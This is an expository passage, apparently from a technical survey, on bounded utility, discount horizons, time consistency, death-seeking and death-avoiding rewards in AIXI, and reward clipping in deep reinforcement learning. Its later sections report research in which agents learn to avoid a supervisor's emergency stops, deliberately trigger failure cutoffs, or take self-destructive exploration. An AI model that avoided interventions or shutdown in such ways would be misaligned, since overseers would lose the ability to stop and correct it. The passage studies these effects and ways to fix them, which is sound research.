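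The same argument gives a lower bound.

The proof works only if there are finitely many possible percepts. If a percept could be any whole number, a utility equal to the first percept would be continuous, because the first percept determines it, but it would have no upper bound. De Blanc's 2009 theorem allows such percepts.

With finitely many possible percepts, an unbounded utility function must be discontinuous somewhere. Suppose each percept is 0 or 1, and utility is the number of 1s before the first 0, or 0 if every percept is 1. After any number of 1s, utility could still be 0 or arbitrarily high, so the function is discontinuous at the infinite sequence of 1s. The 2009 theorem applies to this function because a program can compute the utility as soon as a 0 appears.

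Suppose instead that a program can calculate utility to any desired accuracy from a long enough part of any history. Utility is then continuous. It is also bounded if the machine has finitely many actions and a finite input channel, which limits it to finitely many percepts.

Continuity also limits how much the distant future can matter. For any chosen accuracy, there is a number N such that the first N steps of every history determine its utility to within that accuracy. Otherwise, the same step-by-step choices would lead to a history whose utility is never settled to within that accuracy, which continuity rules out. The agent is therefore almost indifferent to what happens after some step, even without an explicit discount.

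### How a bad prior can control AIXI

Bounded utility lets AIXI compare policies, but its choices can still be bad. A program's length depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Switching machines changes the bound on the number of errors in predicting a computable sequence only by a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI has no similar guarantee.

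Their construction works for any policy that a program can carry out, such as a courier's policy of never leaving the depot. They define an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of environments while the agent follows this policy. Once the agent deviates from the policy, the environment gives a reward of 0 forever. A new prior gives this environment a weight of ½ and the usual mixture a weight of ε/2, so every computable environment still has positive weight.

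While the courier stays in the depot, the two parts of the prior make the same predictions, so no observation changes their relative weights. If ε is 0.01, AIXI assigns about 99% probability to getting no further reward if it leaves. On a scale where the best possible future is worth 1, leaving is worth at most about 0.0099. Staying is worth what the usual mixture predicts, and if that is above 0.01, AIXI stays and never finds out whether the threat is real.

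Bounded utility helps make the threat effective. Since no future is worth more than 1, a 1% chance that the threat is empty is worth at most 0.01. With unbounded utility, a large enough prize outside the depot could outweigh the threat, but AIXI's expected utilities would then diverge.

With a suitable prior of this kind, AIXI scores arbitrarily close to the minimum on Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure. Under another prior, doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can.

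If the agent has a fixed lifetime of m steps, a different prior makes all policies equally good. When there are two actions, the machine behind this prior reads m extra bits at the start of each program and uses each one to decide whether to swap the actions at that step. Averaged over all possible bits, the percepts do not depend on what the agent does. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that this machine is unnatural, since all its programs are longer than m bits. However, there is no accepted definition of a natural machine that would rule out every bad prior.

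Genewein and colleagues note that researchers often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit, because any universal machine can simulate another with a program of fixed size. But they say the choice may matter in practice, and suggest training an approximate universal agent on as much data from interesting sources as possible. For the courier, this data would have to include what happens outside the depot, since data from inside can't be evidence against the threat.

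Leike and Hutter suggest adding a drive to explore. A single positive reward outside the depot would prove that the threat was empty. But exploring can be disastrous if the threat is real. In an example from Hutter, one of two actions leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever. The agent has no way to tell which is which, so no policy does well in both possible environments.

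## Choosing a horizon for AIXI

AIXI's designer has to supply a horizon, a rule for how much each future step counts. Genewein and colleagues list it among the assumptions behind AIXI's optimality. Hutter went too far in 2003 when he called this choice the model's "only significant arbitrariness", since a bad prior can also stop AIXI from ever learning to act well, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) gives the classical agent both a lifetime and a discount factor, although either alone would keep the return finite if rewards are capped. Wyeth and Hutter's agent has no separate discount, but the choice of its continuous utility function also determines how quickly later steps stop mattering.

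### The candidates

In the table, k is the agent's age in steps, and the effective horizon is the number of further steps that hold half of the remaining weight.

| Discount | Weight on step k | Effective horizon at step k | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to step m, then 0 | (m − k + 1)/2 | Someone must know m in advance |
| Geometric | γᵏ | 0.69/ln(1/γ) | γ sets an arbitrary time scale |
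| Subgeometric | e^(−√k)/√k | about 1.4√k | The rate of growth is arbitrary |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k + 1)) | k | Planning reaches only about as far ahead as the agent is old |
| Power | k^(−1−ε), with ε above 0 | about (2^(1/ε) − 1)k | ε needs a justification |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(k ln²k) | about k² | Discounted value can settle while average reward keeps swinging |
| Universal | 2^(−K(k)) | outgrows every computable function | No algorithm can compute the weights |

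A fixed lifetime is the obvious choice if the designer knows when the agent will be switched off. Often nobody knows this in advance, because how long people keep a system running depends on how well it works.

Geometric discounting doesn't require an end date, but it fixes how far ahead the agent looks. Whatever that horizon is, some task requires a longer one. Hutter remarks that a horizon of five moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but much too short for chess.

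Power discounts, which give time k the weight k^(−1−ε), have no fixed time scale. The quadratic discount is nearly a special case. Counting time in hours instead of days multiplies every weight by the same constant, so the agent's preferences don't change. The horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. Hutter compares this to people, who at age k seldom plan more than another k years ahead. With ε = 0.5, the horizon is about 3 times the agent's age, and with ε = 0.1 it is about 1,000 times.

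In the universal discount, K(k) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the number k. The weights do not fall steadily. A very short program prints 10¹⁰⁰, so that step outweighs almost every step near 10⁵⁰. For any computable function f, a fixed number of extra bits turns a program for k into a program for f(k), so step f(k) has at least a fixed fraction of step k's weight, however fast f grows. Hutter preferred this discount in 2003 because, up to a constant factor, its weights are at least as large as those of any computable candidate. A designer can then make the agent less patient by shrinking later rewards. By 2006 Hutter was recommending the quadratic discount instead.

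All the discounts in the table have a finite total weight, so with capped rewards they give bounded utility over whole histories. They differ in how willing the agent is to take long shots as it ages. Suppose it can have a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, or nothing now and a probability p of earning 1 at every later step. With a gamma of 0.99, it takes the gamble if p is above 1/99, at any age. Under quadratic discounting, it takes the gamble at step k if p is above 1/k, which is one in a thousand at step 1,000 and one in a million at step 1,000,000. Its utility is still bounded, but if it is offered the gamble late enough, it will accept any p above zero.

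### The lazy immortal agent

Letting the lifetime grow without limit to avoid choosing a horizon can go wrong. Hutter gives the example of a job in which s consecutive days of work earn s² days of holiday. Each day of work has a reward of 0, and each day of holiday has a reward of 1.

An agent that lives for 110 days gets the most holiday by working for the first 10 days and taking the other 100 off. If it instead alternates two days of work with four days off, it gets only 72 days of holiday. In general, the best plan for a lifetime of s + s² days is to work for s days and then stop. An agent that lives for 10,100 days should therefore work for the first 100.

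Every day becomes a working day once the lifetime is long enough. Day 10 is a working day for every lifetime of at least 110 days, and day 100 for every lifetime of at least 10,100 days. The limiting agent therefore works forever and earns nothing. Hutter had constructed this limit by picking at each step an action that is best for arbitrarily long lifetimes, so that the limit always exists when there are finitely many actions. The resulting version of AIXI needs no choice of horizon, but it gets the worst possible result in this job. The fault lies in the limit and not in AIXI's way of learning, because an agent that knows the rules of the job from the start does the same.

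Hutter also wondered whether the exact lifetime matters much, as long as it is very large and simple to describe, and suggested 2^(2¹⁶) steps. In this job, an agent that lives that many days would work for about 2^(2¹⁵) days, a number with almost 10,000 digits, before its first holiday.

Discounting gives the agent a reason to stop working. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, the best plan is to repeat a cycle of 11 days of work and 121 days of holiday. With a factor of 0.999, the cycle is 35 days of work and 1,225 days of holiday.

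### When average and discounted values agree

A designer may care about long-run average reward but discount the agent's rewards so that there is a well-defined best policy. In 2006, Hutter asked when the two measures converge to the same value. He compared the average reward from step 1 to step m, as m grows, with the discounted value from step k onward, as k grows. The discounted value is scaled so that its weights add up to 1.

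With rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, the average reward approaches ½. At a gamma of 0.9, the discounted value keeps alternating between 0.526 and 0.474, which are the cautious courier's two values divided by 10. The discounted value can differ much more from the average if the rewards come in runs that lengthen by one each time, as in 1, 00, 111, 0000. The average still approaches ½, but the runs eventually become longer than any fixed horizon. At the start of a long run, a geometric discounter gives almost all its weight to that run, so its value swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1. Under quadratic discounting, the horizon grows with age and covers more and more runs, so the value approaches ½.

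The opposite can happen when runs double in length. The average then oscillates forever between one third and two thirds, but the near-harmonic discount puts weight so far into the future that the discounted value converges to ½.

Hutter proves three results for capped rewards and weights that never rise from one step to the next:

- If the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, then whenever the average settles, the discounted value settles at the same number.
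- If the horizon grows at most in proportion to age, then whenever the discounted value settles, the average settles at the same number.
- If both settle, they are equal, whatever the discount.

(The first two conditions strictly concern a close relative of the effective horizon, the remaining weight divided by the weight on the current step.)

Linear growth is the boundary between the first two results, so under quadratic and power discounts either both measures settle or neither does. The results hold for any sequence of rewards, whereas Sutton and Barto's calculation assumed an environment with long-run visiting frequencies. The real world may not have such frequencies, since some changes, such as the loss of an arm, are permanent.

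Without the condition on the weights, the average and the discounted value can differ. For example, if every odd step has a weight of 0 and rewards come only on odd steps, the average can be ½ while the discounted value is 0. The universal discount also violates the condition, because its weights rise and fall.

The second result also applies to the lazy agent under quadratic discounting. At age k, the agent can work for √k days to earn k days off, and for large k the work is a tiny share of its horizon. The best achievable discounted value therefore approaches 1, so the agent's average reward must also approach 1. With gamma fixed at 0.99, the agent keeps working 11 days in every 132, and its average reward stays at about 0.92.

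### Keeping to a plan

Some discounts make an agent abandon its own plans. Suppose an agent divides the value of money by 1 plus the delay in days. Today, $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 to it and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so it plans to wait for the $110. On day 30, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so it takes the $100. Many people show the same reversal.

In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) let an agent use a new list of discount weights at every step. They prove that the agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if each later list is a multiple of the first over the remaining steps. If the lists are multiples, the agent keeps to its plans because multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change which plan is best. Conversely, when the agent chooses between a given reward on one date and another on a later date, its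 choice depends only on the ratio of the two dates' weights. If that ratio changes as the dates approach, some pair of rewards will make the agent change its mind.

As in Koopmans's argument, the ratio between the weights on two successive days must stay the same as those days approach, so if the weights depend only on delay, the discount must be geometric. The economist Robert Strotz proved a version of this result in the 1950s.

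Discount weights tied to the calendar or to the agent's age can follow any curve without making its preferences reverse as time passes. If the agent divides each reward by 1 plus its date, counted from a fixed day 0, then the $100 on day 30 is worth 3.23 and the $110 on day 31 is worth 3.44 whenever the agent compares them, so it still chooses to wait when day 30 comes.

Under quadratic discounting, an agent at step 1 gives up an immediate reward only for one more than three times as large at the next step. At step 1,000, the later reward needs to be only about 0.2% larger. The agent grows more patient, but its preferences between rewards at fixed steps don't change, because at step 1 it already compared steps 1,000 and 1,001 in the same way. Its preferences violate Koopmans's stationarity axiom, since moving two streams of rewards one step earlier can reverse which one it prefers. They also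 depend on when the clock started, so resetting the clock to 1 after 1,000 steps makes the agent impatient again.

A fixed lifetime is consistent for the same reason, but a window that moves with the agent is not. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) chooses a fixed lifetime for this reason, and attributes inconsistency to an agent wrongly predicting its own later actions. A moving window can produce results as bad as the lazy agent's. Suppose the waiting agent gets a reward of ½ for acting at step 1, ⅔ at step 2 and so on, and counts only the current step and the next. It always plans to act at the next step, so it never acts. Game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth also use a moving window, but Lattimore and Hutter think serious failures are rare because few games reward delay like this.

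The agent's loss, measured by its first list of weights, is at most about the sum of the changes from one list to the next. Small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors in a geometric discount, therefore do little harm.

An agent that knows its weights will change can treat its later selves as other players in a game. Suppose it gives three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2, but at step 2 it will give the last two steps weights of 3 and 1. It can take a reward of 4 now and nothing later, which is worth 8. Or it can take 1 now and choose at step 2 between 3 immediately and 1 followed by 3. By its present weights, the total would be 5 if it later took the immediate 3, and 9 if it took 1 and then 3. But at step 2 it will prefer the immediate 3, which will then be worth 9 while the alternative is worth 6. It should therefore take the 4 now, because 8 is more than the 5 it would get by waiting.

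Lattimore and Hutter prove that when the weights have a finite total, there is always a plan that no later self wants to change. There may be several such plans. In the waiting example, one is to act at the first odd step, which yields ½, and another is to act at the first even step, which yields ⅔.

### Horizons and exploration

The horizon also affects whether an agent can learn to act well in an unknown environment. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) use two standards for this in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. Under the strong one, the agent's value approaches the best value still achievable from its current position, in every computable environment. Under the weak one, the gap between these values only has to approach zero on average over time. Under both standards, an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there.

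To meet either standard, an agent must keep exploring for stretches as long as its effective horizon. Suppose a courier earns ½ per step on its usual road and ¼ on a side road. At some point the side road may change, so that a courier that stays on it from some step t until step 2t earns 1 per step from then on. Shorter visits reveal nothing. Under quadratic discounting, the horizon at step t is t, so the change is worth finding. But to find it, the courier has to spend as many steps on the side road as it has already taken in total, and it has to keep doing so in case the change comes later. Each attempt takes up half of all the courier's steps up to that point, so if the side road never changes, the average loss does not shrink to zero. Lattimore and Hutter prove from a case like this that no policy meets even the weak standard under quadratic discounting.

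With a fixed gamma, Lattimore and Hutter's agent meets the weak standard. At step t, it starts exploring with probability 1/t and continues for about log t steps. At step one million, it has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a 14-step burst. The bursts eventually become longer than any fixed horizon, while the share of time they take falls to zero. But the agent is not computable. No deterministic computable policy meets the weak standard under any discount, because one can build an environment that rewards every action except the one the policy picks.

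Leike (2016) explains in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* how the result depends on the discount. No deterministic policy meets the weak standard unless the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. If the horizon does grow more slowly, the BayesExp agent meets the standard by exploring whenever it expects to learn enough. The subgeometric discount satisfies this condition, so a horizon can grow forever and still allow enough exploration.

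Thompson sampling needs no condition on the discount. The agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike proves that the probability that the agent's value is far below the best achievable value falls to zero. This standard differs from the weak one, and it allows infinitely many bad stretches as long as they become ever less likely.

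AIXI itself fails the weak standard. Laurent Orseau proved that in some environments it eventually evaluates its current strategy as good enough and stops exploring, so it misses any later change.

In simpler environments, a growing horizon helps. Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.99, one of ten untried machines always pays 1, and the other nine pay nothing. A full search takes an average of 4.5 steps without reward before it finds the best machine. With a gamma of 0.99, the lost reward outweighs the gain at every age, so the agent never searches. Under quadratic discounting, the loss matters less as the agent gets older, and from about step 450 a full search is better than settling for 0.99. Leike describes a general result of Hutter's for environments with finitely many states and no traps. An agent that maximizes expected return under its beliefs learns to act optimally in all of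 them if its horizon grows without limit, but a bad prior can prevent this if the horizon is bounded.

A bounded horizon makes it easier for an agent to learn the value of its current policy, because its predictions need to become accurate only for a fixed number of steps ahead. Without this bound, Leike's theorem requires accurate predictions of the entire future. AIXI's mixture of programs meets this requirement along the path the agent actually takes, but some simpler predictors do not. *A Model-Free Universal AI* assumes geometric discounting, which has a bounded horizon, and discusses the generalization to other discounts in an appendix.

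No deterministic policy meets the strong standard under any computable discount, because it would have to stop exploring for long stretches, during which the environment could change unnoticed. Random exploration avoids this problem. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) describe an agent, Inq, that meets the strong standard if its discount is geometric or similar. Inq explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn.

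They also prove that meeting the strong standard is dangerous. An agent that meets it has to try everything again and again, since any untried course of action might lead to much higher rewards. It will eventually destroy itself unless it stops getting chances to do so. For an agent in the real world, no longer having such chances would mean losing most of its abilities. The theorem covers every discount with a finite total weight.

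The reward cap allows one exception. If the agent's value approaches 1, the highest possible, no untried action can yield much more, and the agent can safely stop exploring. For other cases, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. This agent is not guaranteed to be optimal, but in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor.

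## How the zero point of a bounded reward decides whether an agent wants to survive

Adding the same constant to every reward can change an agent's preferences, because a run that stops early collects the constant fewer times than one that continues. Adding it to the utility of every outcome instead would leave the agent's preferences unchanged.

On the courier's three-step day, the cautious policy always lasts three steps and has a value of 2. The bold policy has a value of 1 and lasts 2.8 steps on average, because one day in five ends with a stall on the second step. If the owner subtracts 6 from every reward, the cautious policy's value falls by 18, to −16, and the bold policy's falls by 16.8, to −15.8. The bold policy is now better, because an early stall avoids a third step with a reward of −5 or lower.

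The return counts every reward after a run stops as 0, even when a designer shifts the rewards given during the run. With a gamma of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 100, so an agent that stops at once gets 0, the lowest possible return. If the designer shifts the rewards to lie between −1 and 0, returns lie between −100 and 0, and the same 0 becomes the highest possible return. Utility is bounded in both cases, over a range of the same width.

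### Missing probability as death

AIXI has this problem even if its designer never mentions stopping. Because it can't identify in advance every program that will stop printing percepts, its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. The shortfall is called the semimeasure loss, after the semimeasure, which is like a probability distribution except that its total may be less than 1. Suppose two programs match the courier's history, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the second prints nothing more if the courier takes the side road. The semimeasure loss on the side road is then 0.2.

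In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret this loss as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. A policy needs a new percept before it can give another action, so an agent that receives no more percepts can never act again.

Treating missing probability as death is provably equivalent to the more familiar view of death as a state that the agent can't leave. Any environment with missing probability can be extended with a new percept that has a reward of 0, receives the missing probability at each step, and repeats forever once it appears. The probabilities then add up to 1, and every policy keeps its value because the new percept contributes only zeros. An agent can therefore seek or avoid death without explicitly representing it.

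Two theorems follow for an agent that knows its environment, and both use the fact that certain death has a value of 0. If rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent avoids certain death whenever some action has a nonzero value, because that value must be positive. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes a fatal action whenever it has one, because every way of staying alive has a value below 0.

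These results assume that rewards earned before the agent dies still count. Hutter's original definition of AIXI with an infinite horizon counted only histories that never end, while a recursive definition adds up rewards as they arrive. Leike and Hutter compare the two using a choice between a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and a tiny reward followed by zeros forever. Under the original definition, the first option has a value of 0, so the agent chooses the second. Under the recursive definition, the agent chooses the first.

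### What survival teaches AIXI

AIXI doesn't know its true environment, so it estimates the risk of death from experience. For any risky environment, it also considers a safe version that spreads the missing probability proportionally over the remaining percepts. If the risk is 10% per step, each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the risky version against the safe one by 0.9. After 50 steps, the odds have fallen to about 0.5% of their original value. Only about one agent in 194 survives that long, and it is then far more confident that it was never in danger.

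Martin and colleagues prove that these odds never rise. They also prove that if the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to zero along the path it actually takes, whatever the true risk. Only the agent's own death could be evidence for the risky version, and the agent can't learn from that.

The agent may not have this confidence about actions it avoids. Suppose it can stay on a cliff, which is safe, or jump, which is fatal. With non-negative rewards, AIXI never jumps, so its history is equally consistent with the jump being fatal or harmless. It may therefore keep believing that a jump would kill it.

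Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard. An agent that gained from dying would destroy itself once it was capable enough, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. Nobody would have to specify or enforce a forbidden condition. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous and that it is hard to design a safe way for it to end its run. Their result about learning suggests another difficulty, which is that an agent that survives an attempt has evidence that the method doesn't work.

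### The perilous environment

The theorems about known environments concern certain death, but most dangerous actions carry only a risk of it. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent can take a safe action with a reward of 1 or a risky action with a reward of 2. The risky action has a one-half chance of ending the run before its reward arrives. Rewards on successive steps are weighted by ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which add up to 1.

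Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. An agent that always takes the risk has a probability of 1/2ᵗ of receiving the reward at step t, which has a weight of 1/2ᵗ, so its value is

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

If the designer subtracts 2 from every reward, the safe action gives −1 and the risky one gives 0. The two policies have these same values, so the agent switches from the safe policy to the risky one.

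The choice can flip even if all rewards stay positive. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c to the value of the safe policy but only c/3 to that of the risky policy, which on average collects a third of the total weight. The two policies are equally good when c is −½. With rewards of 0.4 and 1.4, the safe policy is worth 0.4 and the risky one about 0.47. The sign of the rewards determines whether the agent accepts certain death, but its willingness to risk death also depends on how far the rewards are from zero relative to the differences between them.

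### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to match a real chance of death. A program that stops printing may just be a hypothesis that makes no further predictions. On this view, the agent doesn't know what comes next, so it considers every way of distributing the missing probability over possible continuations. It can score each policy by its expected utility under the least favorable of these distributions. The Choquet integral, which extends expected value to non-additive probabilities, gives this worst-case score.

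If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, and the score equals AIXI's usual value. But the lowest reward in the perilous environment is 1, so the agent assumes it will get at least 1 at every step, even after the predictions stop. The risky policy adds 1 whenever its reward arrives, which makes it worth 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, compared with 1 for the safe policy. If the designer subtracts 2 from every reward, the scores become −2/3 and −1. The risky policy scores higher in both cases because the assumed rewards shift by the same amount as the others.

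An agent that reasons this way never seeks out the missing probability, since no future is worse than receiving the lowest reward forever. However, its choices now depend on which rewards it considers possible. If it counts 0 as a possible reward, though the perilous environment never gives it, the risky policy is again worth 2/3 and the agent chooses the safe one.

The worst-case score is also easier to approximate for suitable utility functions. As an algorithm runs AIXI's programs for longer, it finds more percepts, so the missing probability shrinks and the score can only rise towards its true value. With negative rewards, the usual value can instead fall as more percepts are found. But Wyeth and Hutter point out that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, and they suggest looking for a principled way to redistribute the missing probability.

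### Episodes that end early

In practice, the same effect can make failure the best option during training. Suppose a courier is 50 steps from its destination and receives a reward of −1 at each step, plus 20 on arrival. Without discounting, completing the trip gives a total reward of −30, while driving into a ditch at the first step, which ends the episode, gives −1.

Many learning algorithms move their estimate of a state's value towards r + γV(s′), where r is the reward and V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. When the episode ends, most software replaces V(s′) with 0. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State* (Kobayashi, 2023) tested this convention on a simulated double pendulum that an agent has to keep upright. The rewards are normally positive, with a maximum of 10. Subtracting 10 from all of them reduced the average score, measured on the original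 scale, from 5,501 to 36 with one algorithm and from 8,662 to 36 with another. The agents kept repeating the failure that ended the episode.

Kobayashi also trained a real robot with five joints to swing from a bar. All its rewards were negative, and an episode ended in failure if a motor drew too much current, so the robot learned to trigger this cutoff as quickly as possible. Kobayashi's solution is to deliberately underestimate the value of whatever follows the end of an episode. With this change, the two pendulum algorithms scored 6,020 and 8,132 on the shifted rewards.

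Kobayashi notes that adding a constant to every reward should not change the best policy in theory, but this is true only if the shift also covers the time after the episode ends. A designer who adds c to every reward also has to add c/(1 − γ) to the value of ending. With a gamma of 0.99, subtracting 10 from every reward means lowering the value of ending by 1,000. The return of every history then falls by 1,000, however long it lasts. In *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) tune the value of ending so that the policy with the best discounted return also has the best undiscounted return.

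Other designers adjust the rewards instead. Many simulated walking tasks include an "alive bonus" for every step before the agent falls. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) argues that earlier work had understated the danger of combining negative rewards with early endings. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) uses only negative rewards for a landing task, where ending the episode usually means success. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) gives a reward for ventilator-free days at every step, which would normally favor longer episodes, but avoids this by reducing the reward to zero as an episode approaches its maximum length.

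Ending an episode can act as a penalty even if the designer assigns none. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) fine-tuned a simulated lunar lander while a supervisor could trigger an emergency stop. When they treated a stop as the end of the episode, the lander learned to avoid stops even with every added reward set to 0, and its success rate collapsed. They explain that an agent can't collect reward after an episode ends, so avoiding the end outweighs its other aims. They fix this by keeping the discounted value of the next state, γV(s′), in the update after a stop, as if the run had continued.

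An agent can also be overconfident if its learning method ignores futures that failure cuts off. In *Arrive and Survive* (2026), agents learn to reach goals by estimating which states they will visit later. The standard method compares only the futures the agent observes, so the agent overestimates its prospects when failure is possible, much as AIXI does after surviving. Correcting for the probability lost to failure improved both survival and goal-reaching in navigation and movement tasks.

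### The sign of the reward in imitation learning

In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a designer's rewards. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and the agent's reward rises with D. Two common rewards are −log(1 − D), which is never negative and can encourage the agent to prolong an episode, and log D, which is never positive and can encourage it to end the episode early.

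*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows that a positive reward can favor going in circles. Suppose an expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, which ends the episode. An agent could instead return from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. With a gamma of 0.99, this detour lowers the agent's return only if the reward for the first step is below about 2% of the reward for the final step. In the paper's example, the ratio is about 63%, so the detour earns a higher return.

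The bias can also make an agent look skilled when it has learned nothing from the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with one that always output 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step and no information from the expert. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls, the agent still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score. But when a robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible, a positive reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

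Their method, DAC, learns a reward for the state after the episode ends, so ending can be good or bad depending on what the expert did. They also tried calculating the value of ending directly from this reward and 1/(1 − γ), but found this much less stable. *LS-IQ* (2023) later used a similar direct formula in a different imitation method.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, calculate when an agent gets more reward from looping than from finishing the task. Suppose the discriminator gives R for an expert action and 0 for any other. At the last step, the agent can finish and get R, or alternate between other actions and expert actions forever. Looping gives 0, R, 0, R and so on, which is worth γR/(1 − γ²) with a discount factor of γ. This is at least R if γ is 0.618 or higher, and about 50R if γ is 0.99.

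They then compared reward functions in five grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, episodes end early only if the agent reaches the goal. In the other three, episodes can also end in failure, for example if the agent touches lava or opens the wrong door. The table gives success rates over three training runs, with 20 test episodes each.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
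|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Same negative reward at every step | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| DAC | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Positive or negative | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

A constant negative reward, which contains nothing learned from the expert, was enough to solve the Empty task every time, so success on that task is not evidence of imitation. *DERAIL* (2020) exposes such biases with two tasks in which the agent can end the episode or keep going. Every reward is 1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm that always favors ending early does badly when the rewards are 1 and well when they are −1.

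DAC did worst in GoToDoor, where opening any of four doors ends the episode but only the red one counts. Jena and colleagues attribute this to DAC's failure to distinguish between endings. Their own reward, log D − log(1 − D), did best overall. It is positive when D is above ½ and negative when D is below ½, so the agent no longer gains by looping if the discriminator is accurate. The goal in all five worlds was to finish, so the experiments don't test this reward on tasks where the goal is to survive. Kostrikov and colleagues had already found that, in such tasks, a reward of this form often teaches the agent to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. This happens because, early in training, the discriminator easily recognizes the agent's clumsy behavior and gives mostly negative rewards.

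## Clipping and rescaling rewards in deep reinforcement learning

Designers change the size of rewards as well as their zero point, usually because neural networks learn badly from very large numbers, a reason unrelated to preferences. Atari games are the standard example. Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) report in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* that the highest possible scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball.

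A value network predicts the return from each action. Training moves each prediction towards its target, r + γV(s′), by changing the network's weights in proportion to the error. One huge error can change the weights so much that every prediction becomes bad. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) explains why depth makes this worse. The last layer's weights have to grow in proportion to the targets. The update to the lower layers multiplies those weights by the error, which also grows in proportion to the targets. If a game's points are 1,000 times larger, the updates to the lower layers are a million times larger.

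No single step size suits both games. The right step size can also change within one game, because the targets grow as the agent improves. In Breakout, random play scores about 2 points and a trained agent scores over 400.

### How DQN clipped its rewards

DeepMind's DQN (deep Q-network), published in 2015, combined Q-learning with a neural network and learned to play 49 Atari games using the same settings for each. To make this possible, it replaced every reward above 1 with 1 and every reward below −1 with −1. With a discount factor of 0.99, its returns therefore lay between −100 and 100 in every game.

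Clipping rewards to between -1 and 1 changes nothing in Pong, where all rewards are already in that range. It is also harmless if every scoring event in a game is worth the same number of points, because it then only divides all rewards by a constant. In Ms. Pac-Man, clipping can change which choice is best. Ten pellets at 10 points each are worth 100 points and a ghost can be worth 1,600, but after clipping the pellets count for 10 and the ghost for 1. An agent that must choose between them should take the ghost by the game's own scoring and the pellets by the clipped rewards, which add up to the number of scoring events.

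Clipping also changes the agent's attitude to gambles. A certain 1-point reward is now better than a 99% chance of 1,600 points.

DQN clipped the error in each prediction to the same range, which can distort values even if rewards are not clipped. Suppose an action yields 100 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise, for an average of 10. The clipped error pushes the estimate up by 1 unit one time in ten, and pushes it down by the estimate's own size nine times in ten. These pushes balance at an estimate of 0.11. Errors this large are rarer when rewards can't exceed 1, so error clipping works better with reward clipping than alone.

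### Pop-Art

van Hasselt and colleagues wanted the stability of clipping without the change of objective. Their method, Pop-Art, rescales the targets instead of the rewards. (The name stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets".) Each update has four steps:

1. The agent computes the target on the game's own scale, using the full reward.
2. It moves a running mean μ and a running standard deviation σ of the targets a small way towards the new target. The size of this move depends on a step size β.
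3. It adjusts the last layer of the network so that every prediction, converted back to the game's scale, is exactly what it was before step 2.
4. It subtracts μ from the target, divides by σ, and trains the network on the result.

Suppose μ is 20, σ is 10 and the network's output for some action is 0.5, so its prediction is 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 25. Larger targets then raise μ to 50 and σ to 100. Without step 3, the same output of 0.5 would give a prediction of 100, although the agent has learned nothing new about this action. Pop-Art changes the output to −0.25, so the prediction is still 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 25.

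The normalized target always stays within √((1 − β)/β) of zero, which is just under 100 when β is 10⁻⁴. This bound holds for any rewards, because the agent updates the statistics with each target before using them to normalize it. A target Y far above anything seen before raises σ to about √β × Y, so dividing Y by σ gives about 1/√β, or 100, whether Y is a million or a trillion.

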